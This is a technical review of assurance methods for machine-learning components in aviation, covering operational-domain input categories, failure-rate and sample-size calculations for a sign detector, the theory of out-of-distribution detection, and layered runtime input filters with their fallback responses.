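Mach 0.3 at 5,000 ft is an input the engineers built the model for, but the model may still get it wrong. Kaakai and colleagues' definition requires nominal data to be "correct with respect to the corresponding ML requirements". This cannot mean that the model's output is correct, because they also list poor model performance as a possible effect of nominal data. If the developers saw the error in testing, the component can detect that input and replace it or switch to another function. If the input is new, the component can only monitor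 for regions where the model is weak, drift in the distribution and outputs outside the expected range.

An input of **Mach 0.3 at −500 ft** can occur when an aircraft takes off from an airport below sea level. The model must not receive this input, but the component must receive and process it. The pre-processing can route it to an alternative function instead, such as a conventional calculation. "Process" could also mean only that the component detects the input and reports it as unsuitable, but the crew would then have no output for the whole take-off. The component's requirements therefore need to state whether it must produce an output or only report the input as unsuitable.

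At **Mach 0.45 and 2,000 ft**, the subsystem is responsible for handling the input. It must receive the input, keep it from reaching the component, and route it to something else, preferably something without machine learning. In this context, Kaakai and colleagues, like Hodge and colleagues, use "OOD detection" to mean detecting inputs outside a declared ODD.

If the aircraft is a heavy freighter on an ordinary take-off, the check is following a wrong specification, and the component will be unavailable on many such flights. Kaakai and colleagues therefore want engineers to analyse outliers found in service and, where necessary, update the ODDs of both the component and the model. The engineers could raise the limit to Mach 0.5 for every aircraft, or add take-off weight as a declared parameter and make the speed limit depend on it. In either case, changing the filter alone would not be enough,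 because the model has not been trained on take-offs above Mach 0.4.

### Inliers and the need for a second source

The fourth input starts as an outlier, with the aircraft at 20,000 ft, far above the take-off envelope. A scaling error then changes the altitude to 2,000 ft. The filter accepts the input because that altitude and the Mach number, 0.35, are both well within the limits.

Kaakai and colleagues say the error results in a control value at 2,000 ft that suits 20,000 ft. That would happen if the error had corrupted the training data, because the model would have learned the behaviour for 20,000 ft under the label of 2,000 ft. If the error occurs in service, an aircraft at 20,000 ft instead receives a value that suits 2,000 ft. Developers can remove inliers from training data by checking units, scaling and data selection before training. For inliers in service, Kaakai and colleagues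 propose cross-checking dissimilar inputs.

A test on the altitude value alone cannot detect the error, because 2,000 ft is a valid altitude. The scaling step removed the evidence of the error, which was in the original value. Comparison with a satellite receiver that still reports about 20,000 ft would reveal a difference of about 18,000 ft. With only two sources, the comparison does not show which one is wrong, but it is enough to justify withholding the output. The two altitudes must also reach the comparison by separate routes, because if both pass through the same faulty scaling routine, they will agree on 2,000 ft.

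A range check catches some errors of this kind. Suppose a component accepts altitudes from 0 to 6,000 metres and a sensor sends feet by mistake. At a true altitude of 2,500 metres, the sensor sends about 8,200, which the check rejects. At 1,500 metres it sends about 4,900, which the check accepts even though it is more than three times the true altitude. The same fault therefore produces outliers at high altitudes and inliers at low ones, so a test flight that stayed low would not trigger the check.

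### Why novelty passes every check on declared parameters

In the fifth input, the readings of Mach 0.3 and 14,000 ft are correct. The engineers declared limits only for Mach number and altitude, and both readings are within them. But the air is warmer than in any take-off in the training data. Warm air reduces engine thrust, so an output that was right on a cold day may be wrong on this one.

A check on the declared parameters accepts or rejects an input using only its Mach number and altitude. Suppose the model's output is acceptable for a take-off at Mach 0.3, 14,000 ft and −13 °C, but unacceptable at the same Mach number and altitude when the air temperature is 12 °C. The check returns the same result for both because it does not use temperature. Any stricter limit on Mach number or altitude that excludes the warm take-off also excludes the cold one.

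The figures Kaakai and colleagues give for this example are best read as notional. Their novelty point at Mach 0.3 produces the response that suits Mach 0.225, and they attribute this to warmer air lowering the Mach number. At a fixed true airspeed, the Mach number is inversely proportional to the square root of the absolute temperature. Warming the air by 25 degrees from −13 °C would therefore lower Mach 0.3 only to about 0.287, and lowering it to 0.225 would require air at roughly 190 °C. The argument about the missing parameter does not depend on the size of the shift.

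They also argue that novelty may not be detectable in operation, because if engineers could detect it, they would already have included the relevant feature among the ODD's parameters. This is convincing for a model that receives only Mach number and altitude, because its input contains no information about the temperature. It is less convincing for a camera. The defocused runway image meets every declared condition, but the blur is present in the pixels, so a monitor that compares whole images with the training images might detect it even though nobody thought to include blur among the parameters. EASA asks that the component's requirements cover both monitoring of its ODD and detection of out-of-distribution inputs.

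An output monitor can catch a wrong response only if the response falls outside the permitted range. A thrust setting of 150% would trigger it, but a setting a few per cent too low would not. Kaakai and colleagues therefore rely mainly on design, where engineers have to identify the parameters rigorously. Once engineers have identified temperature as a parameter, they can either set limits that exclude warm air, which makes the novelties outliers, or collect data from warm take-offs, which makes them nominal.

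Cappi and colleagues propose a way to search for missing parameters in images. They sort the contents of an image by relevance to the task. For runway detection, the runway's shape and main markings are primary, a control tower or tyre marks may support a decision, and the colour of the surrounding fields should have no influence. When the model makes a correct detection, engineers can use explanation methods to see which of these it relied on. If it relied on the colour of the fields, they have found a bias to remove. Engineers also use false detections to build a separate list of features that should rule a runway out, such as the central divider of a motorway.

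Such searches depend on variation in the data. EASA suggests that engineers could stop refining the ODD when the model or component reaches certain performance requirements. If every recorded take-off was in cool air, the model can meet those requirements without engineers learning that temperature matters.

### Overlaps and gaps in the categories

Kaakai and colleagues state that the categories are disjoint for a given layer, but their definitions overlap. They define an edge case as having exactly one parameter at an extreme value and a corner case as having at least one, so every edge case is also a corner case. "At least one" is probably a slip for "at least two", because elsewhere they describe infeasible corner cases as having two or more parameters at their extremes, and their examples of feasible corner cases also have two or more.

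That correction works for a rectangle but not for shapes with more dimensions. The runway detector's approach cone has six parameters and 64 vertices, and every vertex has all six parameters at a limit. An approach at maximum distance and maximum roll, with the other four parameters in mid-range, is far from every vertex. It is still a corner case under the corrected wording because two parameters are at their extremes, but it doesn't meet the requirement that feasible corner cases lie at the vertices.

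The take-off envelope has a similar problem. Kaakai and colleagues draw it as an irregular pentagon, apparently a rectangle with the infeasible corner cut off by a sloping line. Suppose the line runs from Mach 0 at 10,000 ft to Mach 0.1 at 15,000 ft. Its midpoint, Mach 0.05 at 12,500 ft, is on the boundary, not in the interior, but neither parameter is at its lowest or highest value in the table. The point is therefore neither nominal nor an edge case, a corner case or an outlier. One could instead define the extremes of each parameter for a given value of the other, but then every point on the line would have both parameters at an extreme and count as a corner case.

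Engineers would also have to give the boundary some width. Hardly any measurement will be exactly Mach 0.4, so a test set for edge cases needs a tolerance, such as Mach 0.39 to 0.40, and the definitions do not specify one.

The difficulty is different for inliers and novelties. A reading of Mach 0.35 at 2,000 ft can be a nominal input from a healthy sensor or an inlier from a faulty one. The category depends on the value's history and surroundings as well as the value itself, so a program that receives only the value cannot assign the category.

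Kaakai and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme must be formalised before anyone can assess whether the categories cover an ODD in a defined sense and whether they are internally complete. They also write that validation rests largely on agreement within the committee and, eventually, endorsement by regulators. Their analysis mainly considers one model in one component. The assignment of duties to layers still holds despite these limitations, because it depends on the nested limits and not on the exact border between an edge and a corner. But the limitations matter to a team that has to demonstrate that it tested "all corner cases".

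Such a team also needs to check what others mean by "edge case". *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) uses the term for particular conditions, such as unusual relations between elements of the scene, that developers must specify explicitly so that training and testing include them. These conditions are rare but need not involve any parameter near its limit. A supplier using that definition would collect odd scenes, while a customer following Kaakai and colleagues would expect data from the boundary.

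### Later refinements

These terms have come into use faster than they have been formally defined. EASA lists nominal data, edge cases, corner cases, infeasible corner cases, inliers, novelties and outliers for engineers to consider when they define a component's ODD. Cappi and colleagues report a slightly different list, taken from the draft standard, that includes "singularity" and omits inliers. They planned to use the 2023 categories to generate a separate data set for each parameter of the runway detector.

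Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) treat infeasible data more generally in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*. They divide each parameter's range into intervals and then remove combinations of intervals, wherever these lie in the ODD. When physical laws fix the relation between two parameters, engineers can write it as an exact constraint. When they know the relation only from data, they can estimate which combinations are improbable, but they need the certification authority's consent to exclude them. Stefani and colleagues keep any combination whose relevance is uncertain. Engineers using this method need not decide what counts as a corner, and the sloping side of the take-off envelope becomes one more constraint. The method does not help with novelty, because the constraints relate only parameters that someone has already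 declared.

*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) applies the layered approach to a working model that estimates a helicopter's weight at take-off from 14 flight parameters, each sampled 25 times at half-second intervals. The ODD sets a lower and an upper bound for every parameter. Engineers may narrow the ODD where data are scarce, as in the take-off example, or where the model behaves poorly.

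Rules inside the component check whether the input is within the ODD, and the component marks its output valid or invalid accordingly. This differs from Kaakai and colleagues' requirement that the model should not receive inputs outside the ODD, because marking an output invalid does not by itself stop the model from processing the input. Bounds on single values also allow impossible sequences. An altitude that jumped between 0 and 6,000 metres every half second would be within its bounds at every step, so the rules would also have to compare successive values.

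A separate detector, outside the component, looks for out-of-distribution inputs. It could catch departures that no declared bound covers, but Valot and colleagues included neither the detector nor the rule check in their reported tests. They propose to develop the detector together with the weight model in future and to put both in one component, because both need the same input normalisation. A scaling error in that shared step would then affect both the model and the detector.

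## What test results promise about future inputs

Engineers use a model's failure rate on a sample of inputs in a validation test to predict how often it will fail in service. Pai's failure probability, Σ e(x) · P(x), shows when this prediction is justified. The term e(x) is 1 if the model gets input x wrong and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong. For a model with two possible answers, Pai proves that this sum equals the generalisation error, which is the expected error on new inputs. Engineers don't know the input probabilities P(x) exactly, so they estimate the sum by the share of test inputs that the model gets wrong.

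The estimate applies to the distribution that the test inputs came from. If inputs in service follow another distribution Q, the failure probability changes by

Σ e(x) · [Q(x) − P(x)], summed over all x in X.

Since e(x) is never more than 1, the change cannot exceed the total probability that has moved between inputs. If 1% of the probability moves, the failure rate changes by at most one percentage point. This limit is useful if the permitted rate is 10%, but not if it is 2 in 10,000. If all the probability moves, the limit is 100 percentage points, consistent with Shafaei and colleagues' warning that outputs on out-of-distribution inputs can be arbitrarily bad.

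### From a safety target to a miss rate

Pai works through a target of 2 in 10,000 for the detector of No Entry signs in an aircraft emergency braking system. The pilots are the main safeguard, and the alert is there in case they are distracted. Aviation guidance therefore treats a missing alert as a minor failure and allows it a probability of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. Pai takes the next steps from a 2024 safety assessment by Dmitriev and colleagues, who divided the permitted probability among the possible causes. This left 4 in 10,000 per flight for signs that the detector misses. Assuming two signs on an average four-hour flight, they halved this figure to 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation.

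The component confirms a sign if at least 6 of the 12 images from an encounter contain a detection. It therefore fails when the model misses the sign in 7 or more. If the model misses the sign in each image with probability p, and the images are independent, the binomial formula gives

P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(12 − i), summed from i = 7 to 12.

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. (Pai's general formula has the correct exponent, n − i, but two later versions print n − 1.)

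The failure probability reaches the target of 2 in 10,000 when p is about 0.124. Pai sets this value of p as the limit for the true miss rate, and a stricter limit of 0.1 for the rate measured in testing. At 0.1, the formula gives a failure probability of about 1 in 20,000, a quarter of the target. So if the images are independent, a component can meet the target with a model that misses the sign in one image out of ten.

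The permitted miss rate depends on the confirmation rule. The formula would allow a miss rate of about 0.17 if 5 detections were enough, but only about 0.08 if 7 were needed. Requiring fewer detections would also let through more false alarms. Pai analyses only encounters in which a sign is present, and acknowledges that leaving out false detections makes the requirements too optimistic. The calculation also assumes a working, calibrated and firmly mounted camera and uncorrupted data.

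### How many test images are enough

A measured miss rate of 0.1 does not prove that the true rate is below 0.124, since the test images may have been unusually easy. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a large error:

P(|true rate − measured rate| > ε) ≤ 2 · e^(−2nε²)

Here n is the number of independent samples and ε is the tolerated error. Pai sets ε at 0.012, half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124, and accepts a probability of 1 in 1,000 that the error is larger. Solving for n gives

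n ≥ ln(2 / 0.001) / (2 × 0.012²), or 26,393 samples.

Each of these images has to contain a No Entry sign, because the test measures missed signs. If the measured miss rate is 0.1, engineers can then take the true rate to be at most 0.112. At that rate, the binomial formula gives about 1 failure in 10,000 encounters.

Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of samples needed. Half of Pai's tolerance would require 105,569 samples, while using the whole distance of 0.024 as the tolerance would require 6,599. Pai calls the bound pessimistic, because Hoeffding's inequality holds for every distribution, and suggests that a normal approximation could give a smaller number. At Pai's original tolerance and a miss rate near 0.1, that approximation gives about 6,800.

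The inequality holds whatever distribution the test images come from, but it applies only to the miss rate on that distribution. Collecting ten times as many images would give a more precise estimate of that rate, but the estimate could still be wrong if the inputs changed.

Pai also proposes using the bound to set the size of the training set. The formula as printed does not justify this, because it is valid only for a model fixed before anyone looked at the samples, and the training algorithm chooses the model because it does well on the training images. A bound for training data needs a further term for the number of models the algorithm could have chosen, and that term can be very large for a neural network.

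### Twelve images of the same sign

The independence assumption is false for consecutive images. Pai gives a maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, a pilot reaction time of 3 seconds, a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared and a detection distance of 85 metres. At that speed, the aircraft travels about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and 20 metres while braking. This leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for the component to collect its 12 images. These images will show the same sign in the same light through the same lens, and whatever hides the sign in one is likely to hide it in the next.

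Pai acknowledges that the images are correlated, but says the binomial model is only for deriving the requirements. Engineers must verify the component on realistic, correlated image sequences. Pai also argues that random failure lies between the best case, a component that is always right, and the worst, one that is always wrong. On this argument, any component verified against the requirements will meet the target, even if its errors are systematic.

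This is true only if engineers verify the requirement on whole encounters. Suppose one sign in ten is so faded that the model misses it in all 12 images, and the model detects all the other signs in every image. Its miss rate per image is exactly 0.1, which passes, but the component misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the target.

Pai has two requirements for encounters. The first is the target itself, and engineers would need about 15,000 independent encounters without a missed sign to show with 95% confidence that the component meets it. The second limits the share of missed images in any encounter to 0.187, or 2 images out of 12. This limit would expose the faded signs, but a model with independent errors and a miss rate of 0.1 would also break it in about 11% of encounters, so engineers could hardly enforce it for every encounter.

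Correlation also weakens the sample-size calculation. If engineers collect the 26,393 images as complete encounters of 12 images each, they have only about 2,200 encounters. In the extreme case where all the images of an encounter succeed or fail together, the sample is equivalent to about 2,200 independent images, and the tolerance from Hoeffding's inequality grows from 0.012 to about 0.042. A measured rate of 0.1 would then be compatible with a true rate of 0.142, which is above the limit.

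### A change in the mix of conditions

Light is a common cause of correlated errors, because it hardly changes during an encounter. The following figures are invented, and the arithmetic is not Pai's. Suppose engineers designed the component for taxiing by day and at dusk, so both conditions are in-domain. The model misses the sign in 5% of daylight images and 30% of dusk images. Each encounter happens entirely in one condition, and errors within an encounter are independent. By the binomial formula, the component misses about 1 sign in 2 million by day and about 1 in 26 at dusk.

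| Share of encounters at dusk | Average miss rate per image | Share of encounters in which the component misses the sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.051 | 0.00019 |
| 5% | 0.0625 | 0.0019 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.023 |

When 5% of encounters occur at dusk, the average miss rate of 0.0625 is well within the limit of 0.1, but the component misses almost ten times as many signs as the target allows. Putting 0.0625 into the binomial formula gives about 2 failures per million encounters, an underestimate by a factor of more than 800. The average is misleading because nearly all failures occur at dusk, when the miss rate is far above 0.124. The component meets the target only if at most about 0.5% of encounters occur at dusk.

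If a new timetable moves most arrivals to the evening and the share of dusk encounters rises from 5% to 60%, failures become 12 times as frequent. An in-domain check does not detect this change, because it compares each image with the declared conditions, and every dusk image satisfies them. Only the proportions have changed, and the training set may have contained thousands of similar dusk images.

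An operator can detect such a change by counting the encounters that happen at dusk. Out of 50 encounters, 2 or 3 at dusk would be normal under the old timetable, and about 30 under the new one. But this works only if someone has recognised light as a relevant condition and recorded it.

The high error rate at dusk may have been detectable in the test data. At 5% dusk, about 1,300 of the 26,393 test images were taken at dusk. Even under Hoeffding's pessimistic bound, that is enough to show that a measured rate of 0.30 reflects a true rate above 0.124. If the component meets the limit in each condition separately, and errors within a condition are independent, it meets the target under any mix of those conditions. This guarantee does not cover conditions that engineers have not separated. For example, faded signs could be concentrated at one airport, and a high error rate on them could be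 hidden in the daylight average.

Pai recognises that drift in the input distribution could change the miss rate over time. The proposed remedies are to describe the ODD carefully and to consider how long the distribution stays stable, because a failure probability is meaningful only for that period. In the dusk example, the figure of 0.0625 is valid only until the timetable changes.

### Whether poor robustness means a badly defined ODD

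Pai sees mishandled abnormal inputs as a sign that the ODD is inadequately defined, and this view extends to model failures in general. If this view is right, robustness needs no separate measure. Pai proposes dividing the permitted generalisation error of 0.124 between robustness failures and ordinary failures on new inputs, but leaves the details to future work.

The proposal has the practical advantage of making engineers state how often abnormal inputs occur. If they expect mud on the lens in 2% of images, and the model misses every sign in those images, mud takes up 0.02 of the 0.124 budget, leaving 0.104 for everything else. Without that figure, a test on clean images could allow the full 0.124. However, mud stays on the lens for the whole encounter. If it affects 2% of encounters, the component fails in at least 2% of all encounters, which is 100 times the target, while the total failure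 rate per image still looks acceptable.

The dusk example also counts against the broader claim. Its ODD could correctly state that taxiing takes place by day and at dusk, and that dusk accounts for exactly 5% of encounters. The component would still miss the target. The problems are the model's weakness at dusk and a requirement that averages over conditions.

Abrecht and colleagues observe that two networks with the same training score can fail on different inputs, which supports the same conclusion. If the networks share an ODD and only one is fragile, the ODD cannot fully explain the fragility. In conventional software, a programmer can implement a missing requirement once someone has written it down. With a neural network, engineers can use a better ODD to decide which data to collect, but this does not ensure that the trained model will handle those data.

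The proposal is least suited to deliberate attacks. An attacker picks inputs because they cause failure, however rare they are in normal operation. Such inputs have almost no weight in Σ e(x) · P(x), so a model could have a very low failure probability and still be easy to attack. Pai's suggestion to measure robustness by the relative frequency of abnormal inputs suits mud and defocus, which occur with some stable frequency, better than it suits attacks.

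### Whether any detector can recognise out-of-distribution inputs

Engineers can try to detect inputs that depart from the tested distribution. Theorists have studied how far this is possible with only in-distribution training data, and their answers depend heavily on what they assume about the out-of-distribution inputs.

An out-of-distribution detector typically computes a score for each input and rejects the input if the score falls in a certain range. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that for any such score there are other distributions on which the detector does no better than chance. If it rejects 5% of in-distribution inputs, it also rejects 5% of inputs from those distributions. This holds even if the score is computed from the exact training distribution. The proof requires only that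 different inputs can share a score.

In their example, the in-distribution inputs are points scattered around a centre in a two-dimensional normal distribution, and each point's score is its probability density. Reflecting the points from two opposite quadrants into the other two creates another distribution. Every point stays the same distance from the centre and so keeps its score. The detector therefore flags nothing unusual, although half of the plane is now empty. The original distribution could also have produced each of the reflected points, so the example resembles the change of timetable, in which familiar inputs occur in new proportions. It does not imply that a detector must fail on a picture unlike anything in the training set.

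Zhang and colleagues also prove that no detector can be perfect if the two distributions overlap (some inputs can come from either). For example, a rule that rejected all dusk images would reject 60% of images under the new timetable and 5% under the old, but it could not distinguish the dusk images that are there because of the change from the others.

Most statistical tests of whether data fit a distribution examine a collection of samples. A filter in front of a classifier must judge one input at a time, which Zhang and colleagues identify as a source of difficulty in detecting out-of-distribution inputs. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) reports that one earlier approach performed noticeably worse as the number of inputs tested together fell to one. Testing a log of many encounters can therefore reveal a change that an input filter misses, but only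 after the component has processed some of the affected inputs.

### What a detector can learn from familiar data

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extend their 2022 conference paper, *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* They define out-of-distribution inputs as those from classes absent from training, so an out-of-focus image of a runway would not count. They call detection learnable if some algorithm approaches the lowest achievable error as the training set grows, at a rate that holds for every pair of distributions under consideration.

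Out-of-distribution detection is not learnable if the in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs can have any pair of distributions, because the two may overlap. When an image could come from either, whether to accept it depends on the fraction of inputs in service that are out-of-distribution, which cannot be determined from the training data.

Fang and colleagues prove that out-of-distribution detection can be unlearnable even when in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs do not overlap and the family of detectors has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the family can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way. Common neural networks have a finite VC dimension, which guarantees learnability in ordinary supervised learning. For fully connected networks and several standard confidence scores, detection without overlap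 is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough.

Digital images satisfy this condition, but that helps little in practice. If a developer assumes only that the two sets do not overlap, any image missing from the training set could belong to either, so the developer would have to collect nearly all the familiar images that could occur.

The positive results need stronger assumptions. If the inputs are bounded and only finitely many in-distribution distributions are possible, detection is learnable if and only if a single detector can perform close to the best possible both on the familiar inputs and on every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany them. Detection is also learnable with a suitable family of detectors when the input space is bounded and closed and at least a fixed distance separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. Fang and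 colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that such results are too pessimistic because they require a sample size fixed in advance for all distributions, which the paper calls uniform learnability. In non-uniform learnability, the algorithm draws samples until it can meet the accuracy target. It will eventually stop, but nobody can say beforehand when. The table gives their results for methods that must work for every pair of distributions satisfying the assumption.

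| Assumption about familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Sample size left open | Sample size fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | Not learnable | Not learnable |
| A known minimum distance between them | Learnable | Learnable if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the density of one of them changes smoothly within known limits | Learnable | Learnable if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
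| No overlap, and the familiar region is convex | Not learnable in two or more dimensions | Not learnable in two or more dimensions |
| The same, and the familiar inputs have a density | Learnable | Not learnable in two or more dimensions, even if the region's size is limited |

For the second row, the detector can accept everything within a distance τ of a training sample. If unfamiliar inputs are always more than τ from familiar ones, it never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the samples accumulate. Smoothness works in a similar way. If the density of unfamiliar inputs is zero at a familiar point and cannot rise quickly, few unfamiliar inputs can lie near that point.

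For the first row, Garov and Chaudhuri use detectors on the line from 0 to 1 that each reject a single point. No finite sample of familiar points shows which point to reject. The family has a VC dimension of only 1, so the example disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension is enough whenever the family contains a perfect detector. Garov and Chaudhuri also show that no method can guarantee an error below α(1 − α) for all pairs without overlap, where α is the share of unfamiliar inputs. If α is 1%, this limit is 0.99%, just below the 1% error of a detector that accepts everything.

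Their distinction matters for assurance because an engineer planning a test campaign needs a fixed sample size, like Pai's 26,393, before testing begins. Non-uniform learnability does not provide one. Even when a fixed sample size exists, it can be impractically large. If the familiar region fills a ten-dimensional cube and each sample covers a tenth of the range in each dimension, covering the region takes at least ten billion samples. The engineer also has to know τ, which describes inputs that nobody has collected.

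Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well in experiments because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties. Fang and colleagues distinguish benchmarks whose two data sets differ in both content and style from harder ones whose data sets contain similar images, such as two sets of small photographs with different classes. They leave the theory of the harder benchmarks as an open question, which Garov and Chaudhuri's smoothness condition partly answers.

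### Why good models of the data still make bad detectors

Deep generative models learn to estimate how probable each image is, but rejecting improbable images can fail badly as a way to screen out unfamiliar inputs. In experiments, models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to the training photographs.

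*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) attributes this to the geometry of high-dimensional distributions. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but it will practically never occur, because nearly all sequences that do occur have about 75 heads. These sequences make up the typical set. On this account, images of house numbers may also be highly probable without being typical, so a detector should check whether an image is typical. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) takes a similar view and infers that a failed probability test need not mean the model is bad.

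Zhang and colleagues blame errors in the model. They find it implausible that the distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs could produce house numbers, as the typical-set account assumes, although they admit that nobody can test this. They also consider the typical set an arbitrary choice, because replacing one of its sequences with 75 heads by the sequence of 100 heads gives a set of the same size with a slightly higher total probability.

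Their calculation shows how small the error can be. Suppose a million familiar images are equally likely, and a model wrongly assigns 1% of the total probability to 10,000 images that can never occur. Each familiar image then has a probability of 0.99 in a million, and each impossible image has 1 in a million, so the detector ranks the impossible images higher. The model's average log-probability on held-out test images falls only from −13.82 to −13.83, so developers who judged the model by that score would see almost no difference.

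The dispute remains open. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) lists both explanations and a third, that the probabilities depend mostly on low-level features that different data sets share. Whichever explanation is right, the calculation by Zhang and colleagues matters to safety engineers because it shows that a model can perform well on in-distribution test data and still fail as a detector.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers must specify which out-of-distribution inputs matter. Engineers can test whether a filter for the runway component rejects 99% of runway images defocused by more than a stated amount, because they can produce such images and count the rejections. No test could confirm that the filter detects out-of-distribution inputs in general.

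## How a system filters inputs before they reach the model

A filter for the runway detector has to stop images taken outside the approach cone, images unlike the training data and images that the model will get wrong. No single check detects all of these, so engineers combine several. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) identifies three monitoring targets in EASA's guidance: the model's input, its output and its internal representation of the situation. Dario and colleagues built such checks around the runway detector and arranged them in series.

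### One image through the filter

Suppose the camera takes a picture two nautical miles from the runway. The rule check comes first. It compares the position and attitude from the aircraft's other sensors with the six ranges of the approach cone, without using the picture itself. If the aircraft is banking at 12°, the check rejects the picture because the limit is 10°.

A statistical check then calculates four properties of the picture itself: brightness, saturation (the strength of the colours), entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. During development, Dario and colleagues calculated them for every training image, fitted a probability distribution to each property and set limits that exclude the most extreme values, for example the outermost 1%. The check rejects a picture if any property lies outside its limits. If each pair of limits excludes 1% of ordinary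 pictures, the four pairs together exclude between 1% and 4%, depending on how often the same picture breaks several limits.

If the picture passes, the model runs and draws a rectangle. An internal check then compares the logits (raw scores) behind that rectangle with those of correct detections in the training images. Dario and colleagues divided these training logits into groups and enclosed each group in a "box", defined by the lowest and highest values of each score. Logits outside all the boxes suggest that the model is not behaving as it did when it was right.

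The boxes apply to rectangles, so the check cannot assess a picture in which the model draws none. A simple output rule can cover this case. The declared conditions require exactly one fully visible runway, so if a picture passed the rule check and the model drew no rectangle, the model probably missed the runway.

Engineers can also check outputs for consistency over time, for example by rejecting a rectangle that jumps across the picture between two frames. They can reject detections with low confidence scores too, but the scores may not match how often the detections are correct. According to *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the flight-software company Daedalean, about 70% of the predictions made with 70% confidence should be correct. Modern networks often don't meet this standard, so developers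 have to measure how confidence relates to accuracy and, if necessary, rescale the scores.

### Why the checks come in this order

The rule check and the statistical check can run before the model because they do not need its results, but the internal check does and can run only afterwards. Dario and colleagues put the rule check first because they treat the training distribution as lying inside the ODD. The rule check also takes the least computation, since it needs only six comparisons.

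If the limits are fixed, the order of the checks doesn't change which pictures get through, because a picture has to pass every check. The order does affect computing time and what can be learned about the cause of a rejection. A failed rule check shows that the aircraft has left the cone, which the crew can correct. A failed statistical check on the next picture may indicate a dirty lens.

Dario and colleagues add that the internal check relies on values the model has calculated, so whatever disturbs the model can also disturb the check. They therefore want the statistical check to remove clearly abnormal pictures first, leaving the internal check to make finer distinctions among ordinary ones.

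| Check | Information used | Example it can detect | Example it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule check | Position and attitude | Too much bank | Lens out of focus |
| Statistical check | Four properties of the picture | Severe overexposure | Picture upside down |
| Internal and output checks | Logits, rectangles, confidence | Rectangle that jumps between frames | Confident error with ordinary logits |

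Turning a picture upside down leaves its brightness, saturation and entropy unchanged and barely affects the number of edges. The statistical check would therefore accept pictures from a camera mounted upside down.

A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 values, too many for most statistical tests, so engineers first reduce it to a few numbers. If those numbers do not follow the expected distribution, neither do the images. But Cima and colleagues point out that images can fall outside the expected distribution even when the numbers follow it, because the reduction may have discarded whatever was unusual. They also suggest calculating properties for parts of the image as well as the whole, because properties of the whole image can hide a local problem, such as glare in one corner.

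### Which checks are easiest to verify

Rule checks are the easiest, and Dario and colleagues note that engineers can verify and certify them. A reviewer can trace the bank limit of 10° to a requirement, read the line of code that enforces it and test values on either side.

Readable rules are useful even when an algorithm has produced them, because a reviewer can check them for errors. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) used decision trees to learn ODD limits for an automated valet parking system from simulation runs. Under certain conditions of light, fog and sun, one of the learned rules places the car outside the ODD at any speed above 43.79 km/h. Under the same conditions, another places it inside the ODD at speeds above 56.64 km/h if rainfall is below a threshold. The two rules therefore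 contradict each other at 60 km/h in dry weather. A reviewer can find this contradiction by reading the rules, but could not do so if a neural network had learned the same limits.

Verifying a statistical check is harder. Engineers can confirm that the software calculates brightness correctly and applies the chosen limits, but not that brightness and three other properties are enough. The internal check is even harder to verify. Dario and colleagues point out that engineers can learn little about the system's safety from rules about neuron values, so they cannot derive the limits of a box from a safety requirement. Engineers have to judge such a check by how many of the model's errors it catches in trials.

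### What happens after a rejection

Kaakai and colleagues list several responses to an unsuitable input, and a system can also hand the task back to a person. Each response requires something different from the rest of the system.

| Response | What the system does | What the fallback requires |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Withholds the input, so there is no output | Later functions must tolerate gaps and not read them as "nothing detected" |
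| Value replacement | Substitutes another value, such as the last valid one | A limit on how old or inaccurate the substitute may be |
| Routing | Sends the input to another function | That function must work for exactly the inputs the model cannot take |
| Failover | Switches the whole task to a backup | The backup must be ready and unaffected by the same fault |
| Handing back | Gives the task to a person | The person needs time, information and attention |

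Masking can use up a safety margin. Pai's detector of No Entry signs confirms a sign when at least 6 of 12 images contain a detection, and the model may miss the sign in 10% of images. Suppose a filter withholds 5% of images at random and the confirmation logic counts each as a non-detection. The probability that an image yields no detection rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145, above the limit of 0.124. If the images are independent, the component then misses about 5 signs in 10,000 instead of the permitted 2. The component could wait for 12 accepted images, but the aircraft has only about 1.2 seconds to collect them.

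A replacement value becomes less accurate with time. If an aircraft is descending at 700 feet per minute and the system holds the last valid altitude for five seconds, the value is wrong by nearly 60 feet at the end of those five seconds.

Handing back to the crew may be impossible late in an approach. At an assumed speed of 140 knots, an aircraft that enters the cone three nautical miles out is about 77 seconds from the runway. At the near end of the cone it has about 2 seconds left, less than the 3 seconds Pai's example allows for a pilot to react while taxiing. The crew would therefore already have to be following other guidance when the component hands back.

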